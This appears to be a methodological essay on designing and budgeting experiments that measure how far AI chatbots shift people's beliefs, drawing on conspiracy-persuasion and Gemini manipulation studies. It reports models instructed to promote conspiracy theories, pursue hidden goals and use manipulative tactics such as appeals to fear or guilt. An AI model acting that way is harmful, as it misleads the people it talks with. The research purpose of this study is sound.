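About 550 people in Study 1 heard arguments for their theory, so the study sampled about 550 conversations. If their belief shifts had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average would be 20/√550, or about 0.9 points. Because each shift comes from a new text as well as a new person, this standard error includes the variation between texts, which a similar calculation left out in the propaganda experiment. A confidence interval based on it therefore applies to future conversations with the same model under the same instructions, provided they involve similar people and theories.

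The drawback is that nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from the texts. The standard deviation of 20 points could consist entirely of differences between people, or the texts' persuasiveness could have a standard deviation of 12 points and everything else one of 16, since 12² + 16² = 20². The data would look the same either way. Judd and colleagues note more generally that when each participant gives one observation, several sources of variation end up in the residual. An online statistics tutorial, *Mixed effects*, makes the same point about items that only one person sees.

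If a participant's belief shifts by 40 points, the participant may be gullible or the argument may be unusually good. Warnings might reduce the harm in the first case, while filtering the model's output might work better in the second.

Comparing the texts afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because participants help shape them. The first version of the paper reports that belief still rose by 8 to 13 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. This could mean that accurate claims mislead people well, or that some participants chose theories with a good deal of true evidence behind them, which gave the model accurate things to say.

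A researcher could separate the effects of the texts from differences between participants by recording 100 persuasive messages and showing each one to ten new participants. Suppose the messages' effects have a standard deviation of 8 points and all other variation has a standard deviation of 18. The averages for the 100 messages would then have a standard deviation of about 9.8 points, compared with 5.7 if all the messages were equally persuasive. That difference would be easy to detect. But the recorded messages would no longer be tailored to each reader's own reasons for believing the theory.

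### Differences between theories

In Study 1, as reported in the first version of the paper, arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by about 21 points for theories about COVID-19, 19 for 9/11, and 14 each for the Kennedy assassination and election manipulation. These differences are only slightly larger than we would expect by chance (p is about 0.07 in a simple test of whether the four effects are equal).

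The differences look larger when all four studies are pooled. Costello and colleagues estimated each theory's "swing", the gap in belief between people who heard arguments for it and people who heard arguments against it. They left out conversations in which the model didn't argue as instructed. The swing was 38.7 points for 9/11 and 18.3 for Area 51, the military base where the US government supposedly hides aliens. Each swing combines the shifts in both directions, so the shift in either direction is about half as large.

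Participants chose their own theories, so even a reliable difference between theories may be a difference between the people who chose them. People who are unsure about 9/11 may be easier to persuade of anything than people who are unsure about Area 51. Randomly assigning theories would remove this problem, but many participants would get a theory they had no opinion about.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found a similar pattern when models argued against theories that people already believed. Belief fell by about 21 points for the moon landing hoax and 18 for 9/11, but hardly changed for the theory that MKUltra, a real CIA programme, continues in some form. These differences between theories were highly significant among people who heard counterarguments. But only one experiment had a comparison group, which chatted about something unrelated, and the difference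 between its two groups did not vary significantly by theory (p = 0.27). Few participants discussed any one theory, so this result is weak evidence that the theories are alike.

### Four models with very different results

Generating a new text for every participant solves the sampling problem only for one model with one set of instructions. The 2,724 people in Studies 1 to 3 all talked with a version of GPT-4o, and adding more such conversations would not show what other models would do.

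Study 4 therefore tested four newer models from different companies, with their normal safeguards. The 1,272 participants were randomly assigned to a model and to arguments for or against their theory. When told to argue for it, the models shifted belief as follows:

| Model | Belief shift |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 |
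| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory. Its effect was almost the same as in the Study 3 conversations where GPT-4o was instructed to argue for the theory but did not.

The average of the four is about 11.6 points. If we treat these four models as the only ones of interest, the average is fairly precise. About 160 people heard each model's attempt, so with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 13. If we treat the models as a sample, the data are four numbers with a standard deviation of 17.3, and the interval is

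$$11.6 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{17.3}{\sqrt{4}},$$

or from about −16 to 39. The same method puts the effect of a fifth model anywhere between −50 and 73 points, which is useless as a forecast.

Leaving out GPT-5.2 raises the average to 20 and narrows the interval to between 11 and 29, but that result applies only to models that follow the instructions. An average over all four models mixes two separate questions, whether a model complies and how well it persuades when it does.

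Smaller differences between models are harder to detect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five models. When the models had to persuade people subtly, their success rates ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance. No two models differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. All five clearly beat chance, so the overall effect doesn't depend on one model. But the success rate in one group of 80 people had a standard error of 5 percentage points, and with groups of that size quite large differences can go undetected.

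### Should models be a random factor?

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models to rate texts, Kishore (2026) bases the choice between treating models as random or fixed on whether the claim covers capable models in general or only a particular set. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats questions and prompts as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of them.

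When a belief experiment tests only a few models, it is better to report each one separately. The four models in Study 4 weren't sampled from a larger population, and a bell curve poorly describes three similar positive numbers and one negative one. GPT-5.2's result probably reflects a decision about how OpenAI's models should behave, which OpenAI could change in its next release. Four models are also too few to estimate the spread between models well, since an estimated standard deviation of 17 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 10 to 64.

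A researcher who needs a single number can average the shifts across models, weighting each model by how much people use it. If half of all such conversations were with GPT-5.2 and the rest were split evenly between the other three, the average shift would be about 3 points. This calculation treats the models as fixed, so it needs no assumptions about untested models.

The wide interval is still a reason to avoid general statements about what "AI" does to beliefs. One model is enough to support the weaker claim that an AI system *can* promote conspiracy theories, and Study 4 found three that did.

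A model's name may refer to more than one version. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during Study 4, so the 16.1 points are an average over two versions. Kishore recommends recording version identifiers and access dates, and keeping the raw outputs. Later researchers can then see what participants read, even if they can no longer use the same model.

### What happens when the instructions change

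The prompt (the written instructions a model receives) also needs sampling. *Just the Facts* varied both the prompt and the format. In its first experiment, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which tried to talk them out of it. One group had the standard conversation, and the other seven had versions with one change each:

| Version | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
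| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Rated statement leaves out participants' own evidence | 13.3 |
| First rating comes before participants explain their evidence | 10.3 |
| Model persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

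Only the last version was clearly different from the standard one. In that version, the model made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the others. The version with shorter replies used half as many words but kept two thirds of the claims, and it worked at least as well as the original. Facts therefore seem to account for most of the effect, although the last version also lost its sources and most of its precision.

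Each comparison with the standard version had 80% power only for differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect. Excluding the version without facts, the falls in belief across the other seven versions together have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Chance alone would produce about 1.8, so there is no sign that the effects of these seven versions differ, although the true standard deviation of the effects could still be as high as 3 points.

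Whether prompts seem to matter depends on which ones are included in the sample. Kishore argues that prompts should count as alternatives only if they ask for the same thing in different words. By that standard, an instruction to avoid facts and an instruction to be accurate are each a different treatment, so neither belongs in an average over paraphrases.

Even a standard deviation of 3 points between prompts would matter in a large study. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average effect of one model over many reasonable prompts, and individual conversations have a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance formula for the planned study then needs a term for prompts, and the standard error becomes

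$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{\text{prompts}} + \frac{20^2}{\text{conversations}}}.$$

| Prompts | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.3 |

Running ten times as many conversations with one prompt barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the original 500 over five prompts halves it. Messing finds the same problem in simulations of automatic evaluations. When a calculation leaves out variation between prompts and models, adding questions makes its confidence intervals less likely to contain the true value, because the intervals shrink while the omitted variation stays the same.

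The best prompt can also depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested an instruction to persuade with information, which had been the most effective of eight in earlier research. In their first experiment, with 12,988 people, GPT-4.1's effect was 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade and 12.7 with the information instruction. For the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, the information instruction raised the effect by between 0.7 and 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Averaged over the four models, it made almost no difference. Researchers who tested prompts on only one model could therefore have recommended the wrong one for the others. To find such interactions, they have to test each prompt on each model.

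These choices may help explain why published studies disagree. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies. About 76% of the variation in the results was beyond what chance would explain. Features of the studies accounted for most of this excess variation, but a combination of several features can fit only 12 results well by chance.

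*Just the Facts* also compared conversations with single messages in a second experiment, which used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message written for the participant. The difference was not significant (p = 0.08), but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more. Single messages are much easier to record and show to other people, so they are a practical choice for separating the effects of texts and readers. The experiment used arguments against conspiracy theories, and its results may not hold for arguments in favour.

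### Generalisability theory and repeated answers

Researchers in educational testing developed generalisability theory, which can also handle the randomness in a model's answers. The method divides the variation in a set of scores among sources such as raters, tasks and occasions, and the model's randomness can be included as another source. Researchers can then use the results to predict how precise other designs would be.

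Kishore gives an example with simulated data, in which three models rate 120 short texts using four prompts, five times each. Ratings repeated with the same model and prompt agree closely (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a single rating has a reliability of only 0.74 when differences between models and prompts count as error. Five ratings from one model and prompt raise this to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each raise it to 0.88. The example shows why agreement between repeated ratings doesn't guarantee that another model or prompt would give the same result.

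*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to tests in which people work with an AI assistant. Each person meets one random version of the assistant's behaviour on each task, so the data can't separate the assistant's randomness from other noise. Researchers can separate them by running the same input many times. In a belief experiment, though, repeated runs only show how much the texts vary. To find out how much the texts' effects on belief vary, researchers need people to read them.

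Researchers can easily draw several answers per question when a computer scores them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that this divides the variance from randomness within questions by the number of answers per question, but leaves the variance from differences between questions unchanged. In an example where answers are right or wrong and questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and even unlimited answers could cut it by only two thirds. Drawing more answers is worthwhile only while randomness within questions makes up a large part of the total variance.

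Belief experiments have a different cost structure, because the number of ratings depends on the participants. A researcher can divide the same readers among several answers to each question without recruiting anyone. In the planned study of a three-point shift, suppose again that differences between topics contribute 40 of the 64 units of item variance and differences between texts contribute 24. If all the variation between texts comes from the model's randomness, the minimum number of questions for 80% power falls as follows:

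| Misleading answers per question | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 46 |
| 4 | about 40 |
| A new one for every reader | 35 |

Most of the benefit of using several answers per question comes from the first few. Generating a new answer for every reader is the easiest option if nobody has to check the texts, but researchers studying misleading answers need to know which ones mislead. Costello and colleagues had an AI system check 95,707 claims from Studies 1 to 3, far more than people could check by hand. With two to four answers per question, human experts can read them all.

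Detecting rare answers takes many more draws. If one reply in 20 contains a convincing invented statistic, a single draw will miss it 95% of the time. Even 20 replies without an invented statistic are compatible with a rate of 14%, by the calculation Peh and colleagues use for their tests. It takes 59 such replies to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

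## A developer's test with 10,101 participants: what breadth and precision cost

Google DeepMind ran nine studies of one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and published the first results in the documents released with it. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported on all nine, which covered three subjects (public policy, personal finance and health) in each of three countries (the US, the UK and India). The studies had 10,101 participants in total, but they were meant to support claims about each subject, each country and two ways of instructing the model, which leaves far fewer people for each claim.

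Each participant rated one topic from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with Gemini for at least five turns or read a set of information cards, and rated it again. For about a third of participants, Gemini was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another third, it was given a hidden goal but instructed not to deceive anyone. The rest read the cards, which also favoured one side.

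### Thirteen topics

| Participants | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1,217 | 1,206 | 1,167 |
| US | 1,362 | 1,203 | 1,184 |
| India | 1,024 | 900 | 838 |

The policy studies used three policies per country, such as work requirements for Medicaid in the US and a national minimum wage in India. In the finance studies, participants made one choice between a safe fund and a risky one, with one pair of funds for the US and UK and another for India. In the health studies, participants picked sleep, digestion or inflammation and chose between two invented supplements. The evaluation covers 13 topics, counting police use of live facial recognition once because it appeared in both the US and the UK.

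Every conversation was new, so the study sampled many texts but few topics. Akbulut and colleagues turned the ratings into two yes-or-no outcomes. A belief "flipped" if someone crossed the midpoint to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured. It "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| | Information cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
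|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Flipped: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Flipped: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened: policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Strengthened: finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Strengthened: health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Some behaviors also changed. The share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% with the cards to 40% when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and the share who invested a bonus in their chosen fund rose from 52% to 62%. Donations and supplement purchases did not change significantly.

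The researchers compared the conditions with odds ratios and chi-squared tests, which check whether an outcome is more common in one condition than another. These tests have no term for topics, so they treat the 13 topics as fixed. This probably matters little for the policy result. The flip rate was 18 percentage points higher with the manipulative instructions than with the cards, with a standard error of about 3. The result would stay significant unless this gap varied by more than about 20 points between the nine combinations of policy and country.

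Finance had the largest gap in flip rates, at 30 percentage points, but it included only two pairs of funds. With two values, a 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, so the data can hardly support any statistical conclusion about other investments. Readers have to judge whether the two choices are typical.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. They warn that the cards may explain part of this difference, and for strengthened beliefs the cards seem to explain nearly all of it. Gemini with manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs slightly more often in health than in policy or finance, but the cards did so in 58% of cases in health and only 17% in finance. The health cards quoted reviews from supposed focus groups, while the finance cards gave analysts' arguments. Adding a condition in which people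 read nothing would show the cards' own effect, but it would require about 3,400 more participants.

### How 10,101 people become 60

The policy studies had 3,603 participants, or about 1,200 per condition. Fewer than half of them began on the opposite side from Gemini or the cards, so only about 540 per condition could flip. The number falls further as the claim becomes more specific:

| Claim covers | People per condition | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
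|---|---|---|
| All policies and countries | 540 | 8 points |
| One country | 180 | 14 points |
| One policy in one country | 60 | 25 points |
| One policy in one country, argued in one direction | 30 | 35 points |

Comparing two countries is even harder. To show that manipulation works better in India than in Britain, a researcher has to compare the gap between Gemini and the cards across the two countries. For flipped beliefs about policy, the two gaps would have to differ by about 20 points, which is more than the average effect.

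Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these tests pool all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the task as a whole, not that Gemini's influence differed. Health is the fairest comparison because the supplements were the same everywhere, while the policies and funds varied between countries.

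The yes-or-no outcomes also lose information. Even in the best case, splitting a bell-shaped measure at its middle discards about 36% of its information, so the researcher needs nearly 1.6 times as many people for the same precision. Each of the nine studies had about 370 people per condition, which is enough to detect an average shift of about 5 points on the topics tested if individual belief changes have a standard deviation of 25 points.

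### The cheapest way to detect three points

How much would it cost to do better? In the planned study of a three-point shift, the budget has two parts:

$$\text{cost} = N(f + mr) + qw.$$

As before, *N* people each rate *m* of the *q* items. Recruiting and instructing one person costs *f*, each rating costs *r*, and writing and checking one item costs *w*. For illustration, let *f* be $1.50, *r* be $0.50 and *w* be $20. A participant who rates ten items then costs $6.50.

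The variance of the estimated shift was 350/*N* + 64/*q*, and it had to be about 1.15. Many combinations of people and items achieve this, at very different prices:

| Items | Participants | Cost of participants | Cost of items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4,400 | $28,600 | $1,200 | $29,800 |
| 100 | 690 | $4,500 | $2,000 | $6,500 |
| 130 | 530 | $3,400 | $2,600 | $6,000 |
| 200 | 420 | $2,700 | $4,000 | $6,700 |

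To find the cheapest combination, consider where one more dollar does the most good. Spent on participants, it reduces the variance by about 350/(6.5*N*²). Spent on items, it reduces the variance by about 64/(20*q*²). If one of these is larger, the researcher should move money towards it, so at the cheapest combination they are equal:

$$\frac{N}{q} = \sqrt{\frac{350 \times 20}{64 \times 6.5}} \approx 4.1.$$

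That means about four participants per item. Putting this ratio back into the variance gives 530 people and 130 items, and the lowest possible cost is

$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{350 \times 6.5} + \sqrt{64 \times 20}\right)^2}{1.15} \approx \$6{,}000.$$

Using too few items raises the cost much more than using too many. Using 70 more than the best number adds about $700, while using 70 fewer adds almost $24,000. A researcher who worries that the standard deviation across items may be 12 instead of the assumed 8 could plan for 240 items and 650 people, at about $9,000.

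The number of ratings per person hardly affects the total cost. The best number at these prices is about nine, but five would cost only $200 more than ten and would give participants less time to become suspicious.

Detecting a 1-point shift instead of a 3-point shift requires nine times as many people (about 4,800) and nine times as many items (about 1,170), and costs $55,000. Repeating that in nine combinations of subject and country costs about $490,000. Using the same items for each subject in all three countries would reduce the total to about $330,000, but an unlucky choice of items would then affect every country.

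### Real prices

Current platform fees suggest that $6.50 per person is realistic. According to *What is your pricing?*, Prolific charges universities and non-profits a third of participants' pay and companies about 43%. It requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. CloudResearch charges 25% and 40% on its Connect platform, according to *Changes to Connect Pricing*. The minimum pay there is $7.50 an hour, and CloudResearch's *How many participants are you recruiting?* gives $10 as the baseline for fast data collection.

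At $12 an hour plus a third, $6.50 buys about 24 minutes. That allows five or six minutes for consent, instructions and debriefing, and just under two minutes for each answer and rating. For a session of that length, the budget for the three-point study would be as follows, before tax:

| Platform and customer | Pay per hour | Cost per participant | Cheapest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, academic | $12 | $6.40 | $6,000 |
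| Prolific, company | $12 | $6.86 | $6,300 |
| Connect, academic | $10 | $5.00 | $5,200 |
| Connect, company | $10 | $5.60 | $5,600 |

The price of an item is less certain because it depends on how long the checking takes. At $40 an hour, $20 pays a fact-checker for 30 minutes, or 15 minutes for each of the item's two answers. That may be enough for a short reply about one well-known fact. If an item takes two hours, the cheapest study has about 760 people and 93 items and costs $12,400. If reliable software cuts the price to $2 an item, the cheapest study has 380 people and 290 items and costs about $3,000.

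### Why comparing two models costs four times as much

A developer may want to know whether a new model misleads people more than the old one. If the developer tests each model on its own sample of people and items, the variance of the difference between the two estimated shifts is the sum of their variances. To detect a 3-point difference, each estimate therefore needs half the variance that was enough for one model, which doubles the cost per model. Testing both models costs four times as much as the original single-model test, or about $24,000.

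Using the same questions for both models saves money. If topics again account for 40 of the 64 units of item variance and affect both models alike, those 40 units cancel out of the comparison. The total cost then falls to about $17,000, even if experts check a separate set of answers for each model.

### Seventy-seven thousand people and 707 issues

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) sampled many more people and topics than the DeepMind team did. In three studies, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. At Prolific's recommended pay and academic fee, that many 15-minute sessions would cost about $310,000.

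The sample was large enough to measure small differences. In the third study, with 19,812 participants, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5 (p = 0.004 for the difference). Giving models personal information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Detecting an effect that small would cost nearly $300,000 under the planned study's assumptions.

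Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary regression without a term for issues, which matters little with hundreds of issues. If persuasion varied by 8 points from issue to issue, sampling 697 issues at random would add only 0.3 points to the standard error of an average effect. But the first conversations in Study 1, which compared models of different sizes, covered just ten issues, so the same variation would add 2.5 points. Differences between models would vary less from issue to issue, but small differences found only in those conversations may not extend to other issues.

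More recent work has gone back to fewer topics. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers recruited 14,779 British adults to each discuss one of eight real petitions with newer models. That many people gave good estimates for each petition. But if the effect varied by 8 points across causes, a study of eight causes could reliably detect an average effect across causes in general only if that average was about 9 points or more, no matter how many people took part.

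### What money does not buy

Ethical limits apply to a study of any size. The DeepMind researchers told participants about charities, funds and supplements that did not exist, and stopped them from leaving the browser window to check. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz about it. Three minutes of debriefing add about 80 cents per person at Prolific's recommended academic rate, but the limit on harming participants is a more important restriction. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they kept the stakes small, such as a few dollars of bonus.

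Their sample also can't show what happens to groups, to people in long relationships with a chatbot, or to users whose vulnerabilities a model has learned to exploit. The researchers acknowledge these gaps, which more participants in the same online task would not fill.

An experiment's setting may matter more than any sampling error. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, ten times the effect of a chatbot that worked such arguments into eight weeks of ordinary use. A precise estimate from a survey can therefore poorly predict the effect in daily life. Measuring the everyday effect directly is also difficult, because detecting an effect one tenth as large requires a hundred times the budget.

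Participants are also a limited resource. A study precise to one point in each of nine combinations of subject and country would need about 14,400 people in each country. Amazon Mechanical Turk, long one of the main sources of online participants, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Pricing* page. If researchers repeatedly recruit the same people on the remaining platforms, many will recognise the set-up and guess that the AI system is trying to mislead them.

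Models change while researchers collect and publish their data. Hackenburg and colleagues collected data from December 2024 to May 2025. Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2025, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and published it in March 2026. A month later, the study of petitions was published, with results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer can avoid some of this delay by testing a model before release, while outsiders usually have to wait until the public is already using it.

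### Stopping early

Researchers can save money with a sequential design, analysing the data at planned points and stopping if the answer is already clear. The significance threshold has to be stricter, because each extra look adds a chance of a false positive. If the threshold stays at the usual 5%, two looks raise the false positive rate to about 8%, and five looks raise it to about 14%.

A researcher who analyzes the data halfway through and again at the end can keep the false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a shift of 2.18 standard errors each time instead of 1.96. The full study then has to be about 11% larger to keep 80% power. But if the true shift is 3 points, the researcher can stop halfway almost half the time, so the average cost falls from about $6,100 to $5,200. If the shift is twice as large, the study nearly always stops halfway. If there is no shift, this design costs more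 than a study with a single analysis, unless the researcher also adds a rule for giving up early.

The researcher also has to add items in batches. In this example, the study would begin with about 72 items and 295 people, then use new items and new people in the second half. If the first batch included all the items, the second half would reduce only the error from participants. The researcher would also have paid to check every item before first looking at the results.

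### Automated raters

Software is more useful for checking facts than for predicting influence. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. This agreement is high enough for comparing averages and for finding answers that a person should look at, but not for certifying each answer as misleading or accurate.

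Recognising manipulation is harder. The automated judge that Akbulut and colleagues built was right on about 95% of clear examples and 57% of a set of difficult ones. People also found those cases difficult, and a small group of experts agreed with the judge more than with non-experts.

Even a perfect detector of tactics would barely reduce the number of items a study needs if the tactics don't predict belief shifts. If a detector's score correlates at 0.3 with how far each item misleads people, adjusting for it removes only 9% of the variation between items and lowers the planned study's minimum from 56 items to 51. A correlation of 0.7 would lower the minimum to about 28, but researchers would need to test the score on people before assuming a correlation that high.

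### Simulated participants

The most tempting saving is to replace the participants with language models that play people. An early large test looked encouraging. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) repeated 45 marketing experiments with 19,447 simulated participants, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play people with the age, sex and background of the original samples.

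The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions, or differences between effects (27%). They reproduced 83% of findings with an original p-value below 0.001, but they also produced a significant result in 14 of the 24 cases where the original p-value was above 0.1. Because they often produce effects where the original studies found no significant effect, they are poorly suited to deciding whether a small belief shift exists.

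Newer evidence supports this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models with 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that people had not shown. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), researchers matched 176 simulated Republicans one-to-one with real ones, and the model overestimated how well its own rewriting of the news would work.

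Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The simulated answers' resemblance to the real ones was a poor guide to how accurately they predicted the treatment's effect. Choosing the most realistic model or prompt sometimes made the predictions less accurate.

Persuasion research has found problems with simulated participants that matter for choosing items and comparing models. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compares six models with 391 British people who read Reddit comments on three topics. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and none of the models could rank the comments by how convincing people found them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic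 Belief Tracing* (2026) shows that the ranking of AI persuaders can change with the type of simulated person they talk to. Simulated people can also distort the tested model's behavior. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to manipulate, 30% of its replies to real people contained manipulative tactics, compared with 65% of those to simulated people.

A safer method is to combine simulations with a human sample. Suppose 500 people shift by an average of 6 points. A model that simulates the same 500 people predicts 9 points, and for 5,000 other people from the same population it predicts 8.6. The model clearly exaggerates, but it does so in both groups. The difference of 0.4 suggests that the 500 happened to be slightly easier to persuade than the population. If the researcher gives the simulation a weight of one half, the corrected estimate is

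$$6 - 0.5 \times (9 - 8.6) = 5.8.$$

The exaggeration cancels out, so even a biased model can't bias the result in a large sample. How much precision the model adds depends on how well it predicts individuals. In one application that Hullman and colleagues describe, 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human decisions about as informative as 11,275. That gain implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between simulated and real answers. In the planned study, a 13% gain on the human sample would save about $400, minus the cost of the simulation. The simulation would not reduce the minimum number of items.

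Researchers can also use simulations to rehearse a study cheaply. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it on simulated participants. Twelve social scientists tried it and saw a use for it in prototyping, but stressed that the results could not substitute for human evidence. A simulated run can reveal a missing question or faulty random assignment before the researcher pays 530 people to take part.
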